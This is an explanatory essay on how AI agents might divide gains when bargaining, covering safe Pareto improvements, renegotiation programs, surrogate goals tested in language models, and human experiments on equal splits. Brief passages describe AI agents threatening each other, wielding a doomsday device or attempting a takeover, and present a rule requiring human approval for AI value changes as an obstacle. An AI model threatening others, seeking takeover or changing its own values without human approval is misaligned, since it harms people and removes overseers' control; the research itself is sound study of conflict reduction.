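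In 2026, a defender of the rule commented on DiGiovanni's agenda that smart agents with the right decision theory should solve the problem straightforwardly, and cited the policy of probabilistic acceptance. DiGiovanni replied that the policy makes it irrational to threaten an agent known to follow it, but that the threatener might have committed to the threat earlier, when it expected the agent to follow some other policy.

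DiGiovanni's objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on which opponents the threatener expected. Suppose a designer chooses between locking in a demand for 60 percent and following the rule with an even split as the fair point. Locking in gains 10 percentage points against opponents who always give in and nothing against opponents who follow the rule. It loses about 33 points against opponents who have also locked in 60 percent, because the designer's agent would otherwise have accepted the remaining 40 percent five times in six. Locking in is therefore worthwhile only if the designer expects opponents who always give in to outnumber those who have locked in by more than about ten to three.

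A designer who is wrong about that ratio could learn the right one from experience with many published programs, but too late for the first high-stakes encounters. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but objects to treating the capping rule as a guarantee of this.

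## What can agents secure if they never agree on a fair division?

Agents that never agree on a fair division can still agree to make failure less costly. Suppose A's firm and B's firm would go to court if talks failed, which would cost each of them 20. Before bargaining begins, they could agree to walk away instead. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness, and each saves 20 if their demands clash.

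This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who delegate their bargaining to representatives, trusting their skill but unable to put probabilities on what they will do. In the example, the firms could tell their agents to walk away instead of suing, but to treat walking away as if it were as bad as a lawsuit. The agents would then face the same incentives as before. If they behave the same way, they clash exactly as often, but a clash no longer costs the firms anything.

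Parties must agree on a bargaining solution before they can use it, whereas a safe Pareto improvement starts from whatever they would have done otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties about to fight over territory. They could hold a lottery instead, with each party's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. The stronger party keeps its advantage, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

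### Two programs that clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues study safe Pareto improvements in program games, using an example they call the Scheduling Game. Two principals have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

| Slots chosen | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
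| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 has probably written a flexible program, which chooses Slot 2 unless player 1's program is "always Slot 1", in which case it gives way. This program is sensible because it takes advantage of opponents who yield and avoids a clash with those who never do. Player 1's best reply is "always Slot 1". If player 2 believes the same about player 1, its best reply is "always Slot 2". Both players then get 0, even though their programs can read each other perfectly.

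Each player did the best it could given its beliefs, which game theorists call a subjective equilibrium, but those beliefs were wrong.

### How renegotiation programs work

A renegotiation program contains the program that its designer would otherwise have submitted, called the default. It also contains a renegotiation function, which gives a replacement for each possible outcome. The replacement must be at least as good for both players. Player 1's program runs as follows:

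1. Check whether player 2's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run player 1's default against it and stop.
2. Work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Check whether both players' renegotiation functions give the same replacement for that outcome.
4. If they do, play player 1's part in the replacement.
5. If they don't, play player 1's part in the original outcome.

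In the Scheduling Game, the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", so they clash at step 2. If both functions replace a clash with Slot 3, both programs choose Slot 3 and each player gets 1 instead of 0.

Renegotiation may still leave the agents with an unpleasant outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, describes two agents bargaining over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation might lead both to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, which is still a fight but is better for both than the device being triggered.

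DiGiovanni and colleagues show that willingness to renegotiate can't leave player 1 worse off, provided player 2's program doesn't treat a renegotiation program worse than it would have treated the default inside it. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or if both programs renegotiate but their replacements differ, player 1's program acts just as its default would have. If the replacements match, player 1 does at least as well as it would have without renegotiation.

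The researchers assume that players are certain of this and that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, each player prefers some renegotiation program to any program that doesn't renegotiate.

### The Pareto meet minimum

Renegotiation as described so far brings back the original problem. If player 1 wants to replace a clash with Slot 1 and player 2 wants to replace it with Slot 2, both players still get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

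DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable replacement outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players must use the same rule, but they have little reason to dispute which one, because a player who dislikes the rule can compensate by changing which outcomes it accepts.

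The most important outcomes to accept are calculated from each player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's lowest payoff is 1, from Slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, from Slot 1. These two minimums form the payoff pair (1, 1), called the Pareto meet minimum. With two players, each player's minimum is its payoff from the other's favourite efficient outcome.

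Suppose the programs would otherwise clash and get (0, 0). Player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. On a graph, these outcomes form a line from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 adds the mirror image, a line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The lines meet only at (1, 1), so each player gets at least 1.

The addition is meant to be safe for player 1 because player 2 could have had 1 anyway by accepting Slot 1. Player 1 therefore doesn't reward player 2 for refusing, which the capping rule also aims to avoid, but the addition does remove the penalty for refusing.

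The outcomes player 1 adds to its set must depend on what would otherwise happen. Suppose player 2 had written a different program, and the two programs would otherwise produce an outcome worth (2, 0.8). If player 1 added (1, 1), the selection rule might pick that instead, and player 1 would get 1 rather than 2. So in this case player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2.

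DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well by making additions of this kind. If both make them, both are sure to get at least the Pareto meet minimum. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- A program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiating opponent just as it would treat that opponent's default.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to the additions by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted.
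- If the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the selection rule's current choice, its new choice is at least as good for both.

As before, indifferent players choose to accept more outcomes. They don't need to agree about fairness, and their beliefs about which program the other will submit can be wrong. The economist Matthew Rabin, who introduced the Pareto meet minimum, had shown that players who talk before a game can be sure of this minimum if they know each other's strategies, but not if they only guess them.

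The guarantee can't be higher without stronger assumptions. Suppose player 1 is almost sure that player 2 will accept any outcome worth up to 2.98 to player 1. Player 1 then has no reason to accept outcomes that give player 2 more than 1.02. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, the best outcome that both accept is (1.02, 1.02), even though a fair coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can end up this close to the minimum even if they renegotiate for many rounds and both gain in every round. Each keeps its offers small because it expects the other to concede nearly everything by the end.

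### What this gives A and B

In the three-plan example, each agent gets 0 from the other's favourite plan. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), so the guarantee gives the agents no more than they would get without an agreement.

Guaranteeing the Pareto meet minimum would help if conflict harmed both agents. For example, if failed talks led to the lawsuit, the disagreement point would be (−20, −20). The efficient plans would be worth the same as before, so the Pareto meet minimum would still be (0, 0). Each agent would be sure to avoid a loss of 20, but they could still waste the project's surplus.

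The guarantee can also be lopsided. Without B's favourite plan, the worst efficient outcome for A is the middle plan, which gives it 40. The Pareto meet minimum is then (40, 0), so A is guaranteed 40 and B nothing. This gives each agent only what it could have had by giving in completely, so it isn't a compromise between two ideas of fairness.

A and B could choose to accept more. If each accepted every outcome within its cap under the capping rule, renegotiation would lead to the same compromise, such as (40, 28.6). But the theorem doesn't show that either agent would want to accept this much. Once A accepts outcomes that give B more than B's minimum, B has a reason to withdraw outcomes that A likes better, which makes the assumption about withdrawals implausible.

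### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs have to inspect each other's code closely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that need only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises about a player's behavior that others can check by watching what the player does.

One type of safe Pareto improvement is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions, such as suing. In another, the players promise to settle the real dispute by the result of a token game, which has no stakes of its own. A simulated war could be the token game if both sides honoured its result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements, but notes that such comparisons have limits.

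Disarmament can leave an agent worse off. If only A's firm gives up the right to sue, for example, B might insist on more. To show that a change helps both sides, one needs assumptions about how they will play the new game. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, one typically assumes that players won't use a strategy if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they will play games with the same structure in the same way.

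### Surrogate goals

A single agent can also try to make conflict less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea that Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. Suppose A can spend 10 to damage B's business by 40, and threatens to do so unless B makes a concession. B's designer could make B's agent care as much about A burning 10 of its own money as it does about that damage. A can then threaten to burn the money instead, and B's agent is just as likely to give in.

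If B's agent gives in 70 percent of the time, A has to carry out its threat the other 30 percent. An ordinary threat then does 12 in damage to B's firm on average, whereas a threat to burn money does none. A gets the concession just as often and pays the same amount when B's agent refuses. Unlike threat-resistant solutions, which try to stop A from profiting, a surrogate goal lets A profit as much as before, so A has no reason to object to it.

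A needs a reason to switch to the surrogate threat, since the two threats would otherwise work equally well. B's agent could give in slightly less often to ordinary threats, or it could give in to a slightly smaller surrogate threat, so that A only has to threaten to burn 9. The surrogate goal must also be credible. If A suspects that B's agent doesn't mind the burning, A will threaten the business instead.

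Oesterheld has pointed out that even if surrogate goals improve on an agent's default behaviour, they aren't necessarily better than every alternative. B's designer might do better with an agent that never gives in to threats.

### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes the first experiments on whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

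The models had to decide whether to give in to each threat. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to the surrogate threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. The researchers collected 20 responses per scenario to estimate these frequencies. They had to write the basic prompt carefully, because some models initially never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

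They compared four methods:

- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure that asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

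In the three-step procedure, each step is a separate conversation. The model that responds never sees the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that burning money would do no real harm.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the simple prompt was much worse. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

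The three-step procedure changed the models' other behaviour least. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

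These are old models, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt much better. The scenarios also had no live opponent, which is a more serious limitation. The experiments show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one. The three-step procedure may have an advantage here, because another agent could read the code that connects the steps, even though it couldn't read the model's weights.

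### Why protection might raise demands

A safe Pareto improvement is safe only relative to the strategies the agents start with, and they may choose more aggressive strategies if they expect protection. Suppose player 2 in the Scheduling Game thinks there is a 20 percent chance that player 1 will give way. Insisting on Slot 2 is then worth 0.6 on average, so player 2 does better to accept Slot 1 and get 1. If a safe Pareto improvement changes the result of a clash from (0, 0) to (1, 1), insisting is worth 1.4, so player 2 insists. If player 1 insists too, the outcome is (1, 1) instead of the (3, 1) they would have reached without the protection, and player 1 loses 2.

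The research agenda that DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026 treats this as a central problem. An agent that expects protection to make the other side greedier may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that it might impose on the other side:

- Participation independence: the other side demands the same amount as it would have if the agent hadn't taken part.
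- Foreknowledge independence: the other side demands the same amount as it would have if it had known beforehand that the agent wouldn't take part.

Player 2 meets participation independence because it submits its program without knowing what player 1 has submitted. But it would have accepted Slot 1 if it had known player 1 wouldn't renegotiate, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Some researchers think this second condition matters too, although DiGiovanni says the argument for it is less clear. One advantage of meeting it is that an agent won't clash more often with opponents that refuse to renegotiate.

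DiGiovanni also lists assumptions behind the Pareto meet minimum result that need more work. One is that the agents commit simultaneously. If one agent can announce its commitment first, it might influence what the other commits to. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the researchers still need to check the details.

The assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation is more doubtful. The published program offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer, so opponents have little to lose by bargaining harder. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder in response. DiGiovanni expects this to work but hasn't confirmed it formally. It could still fail if agents set their demands using crude information, such as whether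 the other side renegotiates at all. A later post from the Center on Long-Term Risk also considers agents that might opt out to signal that they are aggressive.

Finally, each agent must be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. This is easy with short programs but much harder with neural networks. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem, because the other side may only need to check that the agent's goals have changed.

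The timing of a surrogate goal matters, however. If B's agent adopts the goal before setting its demands, it has a reason to keep them moderate, because it now cares about the surrogate threats that high demands might provoke. If the demands come first, whoever sets them can expect the harm to fall on the surrogate goal and may ask for more. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, DiGiovanni describes a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which would block a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had left no humans to ask.

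## Which splits do people settle on in the laboratory?

Even after two agents have made failure to agree less harmful, they can avoid it only if they expect the same division. People often form matching expectations without any theory of bargaining, as Schelling's informal surveys suggested. Experimenters have since paid people real money and varied one feature of the problem at a time. They found that Schelling was right about people whose interests coincide but too optimistic about people whose interests conflict.

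### Choosing without talking

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of people choose between the letters X and Y without communicating. Both people earned money only if they chose the same letter. When a match on either letter paid each person 5 dollars, 76 percent chose X. Two people picked at random would match 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins.

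The researchers then changed the payoffs slightly, so that a match on X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, and a match on Y paid the reverse. Only 33 percent of the first players and 61 percent of the second players chose X, so a random pair would match 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. In some versions, a payoff difference of just 2 percent pushed the match rate below chance.

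Crawford and colleagues explain this with a level-k model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player acts on impulse and leans towards whichever option pays her more, using the label only to break ties. A level-1 player assumes the other player is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. The model usually assumes that level-0 players exist only in other players' reasoning.

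Suppose people imagine that a level-0 player chooses her favourite letter 53 percent of the time. A level-1 player who gives way earns 5 dollars with probability 0.53, or 2.65 dollars on average. Holding out for 6 dollars earns him an average of 0.47 × 6 = 2.82 dollars, so he holds out. If his favourite paid only 5.10 dollars, holding out would earn 2.40 on average, and he would give way. A level-2 player does the opposite of a level-1 player in each case. Two players at the same level always clash because they both hold out or both give way. When the payoffs are equal, the label breaks the tie at level 0, and players at all higher levels follow it.

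In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people would choose the focal option if enough money depended on it. Each of 288 students chose once between the letters A and B. In the unequal games, each player's favourite letter paid that player 20 percent more than the other letter.

| Payoff for a match | Chose A, equal payoffs | Chance of a match, equal payoffs | Chance of a match, unequal payoffs |
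|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| £5 | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| £15 | 98% | 96% | 50% |

So the highest stakes made coordination nearly perfect when there was nothing to disagree about, and made no difference when there was.

Letters are a rather weak hint, and a better one still has some effect. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) showed 118 participants a table with two discs and the two players' bases at opposite ends. Each player claimed discs, and if both claimed the same one, neither earned anything. The natural rule is to take the disc nearer one's own base. When both discs were worth 10 pounds to each player, 86 percent claimed only the nearer one.

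In the version with a conflict, one disc was worth 11 pounds to either player and the other was worth 10. The 10-pound disc was claimed by 77 percent of the players nearer to it, but only 62 percent of those nearer the 11-pound disc claimed that one, even though the rule favoured them. This fits the level-k model, in which a player who expects a rival to claim the better disc takes the other one.

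These choices imply that a random pair would get one disc each about 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when both discs were equally far from both players. Closeness therefore helped, but far less than it did without a conflict, when the rate was 74 percent. When one disc was worth more than twice as much as the other, closeness raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points.

Isoni and colleagues suspected that experiments exaggerate the problem by telling every player all the payoffs, so they hid the values in some rounds. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, 75 percent claimed the nearer disc, which implies a success rate of 59 percent. When each player knew only their own values, they acted on them, although this didn't help them coordinate, and the success rate was about 52 percent. Agents that can read each other's code and know all the payoffs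 are in the full-information condition, which isn't the best one for following a hint.

People follow a hint more often when it is more obvious. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) asked 210 people to pick a slice of a pie with one red slice and the rest white. Going from two slices to eleven made the red one stand out more and raised the share of people choosing it by about 20 percent, even in games where the players wanted different slices. Adding slices had little effect when the outcomes also differed in how unequal they were or in their total value. In a second experiment, 98 people saw pies of every size, and they chose red more often even when the pie was small. The researchers think that once people noticed they could use the red slice to coordinate, they did the same with the other pies.

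Payoffs can also provide the hint. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and others in which players who couldn't communicate had to match on one of three payoff pairs: (10, 9), (9, 10) or (9, 9). Of these players, 69 percent chose (9, 9), even though each of the other pairs is better for one player and no worse for the other. When the researchers replaced (9, 9) with (9, 8), only about 6 percent chose the third pair. It was still the odd one out, so what had attracted people to (9, 9) was its equal payoffs.

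### Bargaining over money

In an early test of Nash's axioms, *Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974), 30 pairs bargained under three sets of conditions. The results agreed with symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the pairs "constantly violated" scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare their utilities whenever they can.

A defender of Nash could reply that money isn't utility, so the way people divide money doesn't show which utilities they were comparing. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf largely avoided this problem by having players bargain over lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was that player's chance of winning a personal cash prize.

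Suppose A's prize is 20 dollars, B's prize is 5, and there are 100 tickets. Each player either wins or doesn't, so the chance of winning serves as a utility whatever the player's attitude to risk. In these units the problem is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 50 tickets. For equal expected earnings of 4 dollars each, A would need 20 tickets and B 80.

In this experiment and its successors, agreements leaned towards equal expected earnings. This tendency seems to depend on what the players know about each other's prizes, since nobody can equalise earnings without knowing both. But in Nash's theory, a player's prize only sets the unit of that player's utility, so revealing it shouldn't affect the division.

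*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports the broadest test of the axioms. Its 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, played the owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens by exchanging offers and messages, and earned money for the eggs. The twelve versions of the problem differed in how many eggs each farmer's hens laid, how many hens each farmer would get without a deal, and whether a heavy tax applied above some level of income.

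About 86 percent of pairs reached a deal, and 99 percent of deals divided all the hens. When the farms were identical, 86 percent of pairs in Paris and 93 percent in Tokyo split the hens equally. Taxes that removed only outcomes people weren't choosing had no significant effect, which supports independence. Taxes that removed the usual agreement lowered the taxed farmer's earnings, as monotonicity requires.

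The agreements were far from scale invariant. If one farmer's hens lay two eggs each and the other's lay one, scale invariance still requires that each farmer get 75 hens. The most common agreement gave 50 hens to the farmer with the better hens and 100 to the other, so that both earned the same. On average, a farmer received about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg per hen. Another 84 people bargained over tokens instead of hens, with much the same results.

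### Deal me out

A rule called deal-me-out came closest to these agreements on average. It divides the payoffs equally unless one side would then get less than its fallback, in which case that side gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest. Suppose the two farmers' fallbacks are 180 and 30, and an equal division would give each of them 100. Because 100 is less than the first farmer's fallback, the rule gives that farmer 180 and the other 60.

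| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian (equal gains over the fallbacks) | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal division (equal payoffs, whatever the fallbacks) | 20.6 | 46% |

Equal division was the most common agreement, but it ranked only fifth by average distance from the agreements people reached. It is far off whenever one side has a strong fallback and insists on getting at least that much. Deal-me-out gives the same answer as equal division when neither side has a strong fallback, and it avoids those large errors.

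Deal-me-out still describes the hard cases poorly. In four of the five versions where an equal division would have cost the stronger side money, Navarro and Veszteg found more equal divisions than deal-me-out agreements, and in most of these versions the two rules together accounted for less than half of the agreements. Equal divisions became less common as they cost the stronger side more. When the stronger side had to give up 17 percent of its fallback for an equal division, 32 percent of agreements were equal. That share fell to about 19 percent when it had to give up 44 percent of its fallback, and to zero when it had to give up 62 percent.

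Overall, about 15 percent of agreements gave one side less than its fallback, the amount it would have got by walking away. Kalai and Smorodinsky had ruled out such agreements. In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the side with the lower fallback had refused to earn less than its partner, even when offered more than its fallback.

In the three-plan example, both fallbacks are 0, so deal-me-out picks the middle plan. If A had another project worth 60, the rule would give (60, 26.7), as would Rubinstein's haggling model. In both, a fallback affects the split only if it is worth more than the agent would otherwise get. Under deal-me-out, A can gain by improving its own fallback but not by damaging B's, an advantage its supporters might emphasize more. If A threatens to push B's fallback down to −40, the rule still gives (40, 40), whereas the egalitarian solution moves to (64, 24).

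However, deal-me-out needs even more comparability than the egalitarian solution does. It compares payoffs, not just gains, so it needs a common zero point as well as a common unit. Adding 20 to all of A's utilities, including the one for no agreement, doesn't change what A wants, but it would move the deal-me-out split from (40, 40) to (24, 44), measured on the original scale. This problem doesn't arise in the laboratory, because zero obviously means earning nothing.

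### When half is less than one side already has

Navarro and Veszteg's participants got their fallbacks by luck, and people may be more willing to use an advantage they have earned. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 participants, mostly students, translate strings of letters into numbers. Each correct string added 15 pence to the participant's fallback in bargaining over 10 pounds. The researchers secretly gave some people longer strings, so that in about a quarter of the pairs, one side had a fallback of more than 5 pounds.

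When the parties divide a fixed sum like this one, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give them equal gains over their fallbacks. An extra pound on your fallback should raise your share by 50 pence, and an extra pound on mine should lower it by 50 pence. The next table shows how strongly agreements responded to the two fallbacks, as a percentage of this prediction. Some pairs made one simultaneous demand each, as in Nash's demand game, while others had two minutes to exchange offers.

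| | One demand each | Exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half | 25% | 68% |
| One fallback above half | 72% | 87% |

Equal splits explain much of this pattern. When neither fallback was above half, equal splits made up 54 percent of the agreements in the demand game and 42 percent of those in the exchange of offers. When one fallback was above half, the figures fell to 5 and 8 percent. People therefore often follow the 50–50 norm when it only reduces the stronger side's gain, but rarely when it would leave that side with less than its fallback.

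The table is also evidence against deal-me-out as an exact description, because that rule predicts no response in the first row. The response was small in the demand game, where asking for more than half is risky, and substantial when people could make offers and see the replies.

An earlier experiment had suggested a much stronger norm. Anbarci and Feltovich report that Hoffman and Spitzer found many equal splits in 1982, even though one side's fallback was around 80 percent of the total. But the participants bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together. In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer let some participants win the stronger position in a game of skill and told them that using it was acceptable. On average, the winners still took less than their fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich's participants never learned who their partners were, which may be why so few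 of them gave money away.

People also treat an exactly equal split differently from a nearly equal one. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment in which a proposer could demand either 85 percent of a sum or one other share. Fewer people demanded 85 percent when the alternative was 50 percent than when it was 45 or 55. A dislike of inequality that simply grew with its size would not explain why people chose 50 percent more often than either 45 or 55.

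### Equality against a larger total

In all the fixed-sum experiments, an equal split also gives the largest possible total, so these experiments can't show what people would give up for equality. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, separated equality from the largest total. They gave 112 people a short list of contracts and two minutes to chat and agree on one. Both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree. One set of games offered an equal contract and two unequal ones, (40, 120) and (120, 40). Another set left out one of the unequal contracts.

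| Equal contract | Share of pairs choosing it over two unequal contracts | Share choosing it over one |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 95% | 93% |
| (70, 70) | 83% | 91% |
| (60, 60) | 79% | 64% |
| (50, 50) | 46% | 32% |
| (40, 40) | 4% | 5% |
| (30, 30) | 7% | 0% |

Neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's fits the middle column if we treat the money as utility. Nash's rule picks the equal contract in the first two rows, where that contract has the largest product, and an unequal one in the rest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the equal contract in the first four rows. The actual decline in the column was gradual at first, which suggests that people differ in how much they care about equality and about the total. It became abrupt at (40, 40), where one side could gain 80 without the other losing anything.

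People who could talk hardly ever settled for an equal contract that wasted money, whereas silent players mostly chose (9, 9) even though (10, 9) was available. The amounts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that silent players chose equality mainly because it was a safe guess, and that people don't insist on it once they can coordinate in other ways.

Pairs with two mirror-image unequal contracts often made their own lottery by playing rock-paper-scissors, typing their moves at an agreed second. The loser almost always kept to the result, though nothing forced them to. Almost nobody did this when there was only one unequal contract. People were willing to use chance to choose between mirror-image contracts, but not to settle conflicts in general. They therefore seem unlikely to find the Nash solution to the three-plan example, which requires a lottery with odds of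 five to one.

Comparing the two columns of percentages tests independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under independence, a pair that would choose (50, 50) from three contracts should still choose it after one of the others is removed. Yet the share choosing it fell from 46 to 32 percent. Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect, because the equal contract is more attractive when it lies between two extremes. Averaged over all the games, the effect was small and only just significant, with the share falling from about 40 to 35 percent. In the second row of the table, the share rose.

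Nydegger and Owen had found no such effect, but their test was easier to pass. They capped one player's share of a dollar at 60 cents, and people went on splitting the dollar equally. An equal split gave the same total as any other, so people did not have to choose between equality and a larger total. Independence seems to hold when one outcome is obviously attractive, and to weaken when people are torn between outcomes.

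These results suggest that most pairs of students in A and B's position would choose the middle plan if the three plans paid money and lotteries weren't allowed. Moving from the middle plan to A's favourite gains A 1.5 for every 1 that B loses. In the experiment, moving from the (70, 70) contract to an unequal one gained one side about 1.7 for every 1 that the other lost, and at least 83 percent of pairs chose (70, 70). The unequal contracts also left the worse-off side with 40, whereas A's favourite plan leaves B with nothing.

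### Do human habits carry over to AI agents?

These results matter mainly because people will write, buy and approve the agents. Many people already expect others to divide money equally, and that expectation helps sustain the norm. The norm held in both Paris and Tokyo, and with both hens and tokens. Equal division is therefore a reasonable starting point for a designer who has to guess what strangers have built into their agents. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have learned the same habits, and researchers can test this directly.

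The silent experiments are also relevant to agents that can read each other's code, because designers who submit their agents at the same time can't see each other's choices. Like Crawford and colleagues' players, each designer has to decide whether to insist or give way, and two designers who reason the same number of steps ahead can still clash.

However, the participants had advantages that A and B lack. Their payoffs were in money, which gave them a common unit and a common zero, and they could usually see both amounts on the screen. The equal-split norm can't be applied to two utility functions that share neither a unit nor a zero. If the firms behind A and B can state their gains in money, the human evidence applies fairly directly. If not, it mainly shows that people use a common scale whenever they find one, which doesn't help a designer choose a scale. The evidence doesn't weaken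 the philosophical case for scale invariance, which concerns payoffs that nobody can compare.

The participants also shared a culture, and some focal points don't work across cultures. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, describe a study by Bardsley and others in which people tried to pick the same city. Dutch participants chose from Mannheim and four capitals, and 44 percent picked Mannheim, the only city that wasn't a capital. English participants chose from Calais and four capitals, and 61 percent picked Paris. The lists were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a Dutch participant paired with an English one might well have failed to match.

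Even people from the same university miss focal points that are easy to describe. Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked students in San Diego to try to choose the same name from a list of three. Given two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin. Given Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 percent chose Shanghai, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. Yet when asked to find the name that differed from the others, 92 percent picked Shanghai. Students could see the rule but didn't think to use it when all the names were famous. A program that always looks for the odd one out would avoid this problem if the other program's designer had thought of the same rule.

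The human norm of equal splits seems to depend partly on conditions that transparency would change. Equal splits were more common when people made one blind demand than when they could exchange offers, and agents that verify each other's commitments have less reason to choose an equal split as a safe guess. Face-to-face bargainers also gave up far more for equality than anonymous ones did, and a firm's negotiators may feel little embarrassment about using a stronger position against people they never meet. I therefore expect agents built by self-interested firms to divide surpluses less equally than students do, particularly when one firm has a good alternative to a deal.

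Firms that want to keep the norm's benefits could agree on a rule before they know who it will favour. Isoni and colleagues' participants followed the closeness hint more successfully when nobody knew which disc was worth more to whom. The improvement was only about 5 to 10 percentage points, but it came from withholding information that transparent agents would otherwise have from the start.

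## How do current AI models divide a surplus?

Companies already use language models to negotiate. Walmart's AI agents, for example, agree contracts with thousands of its smaller suppliers. Researchers have begun to measure how such agents divide the gains, but nearly all study models that follow a prompt and can't see how the other side decides. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents like A and B. A few experiments let agents read each other's strategies, but so far only in games where both sides are in equivalent positions.

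### Matching without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. In one version respondents just pick an option, and in another they score only if they pick the same option as an unseen partner.

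Each score below is the chance that two respondents choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of 1, and perfect agreement when there are five options gives a score of 5.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
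| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

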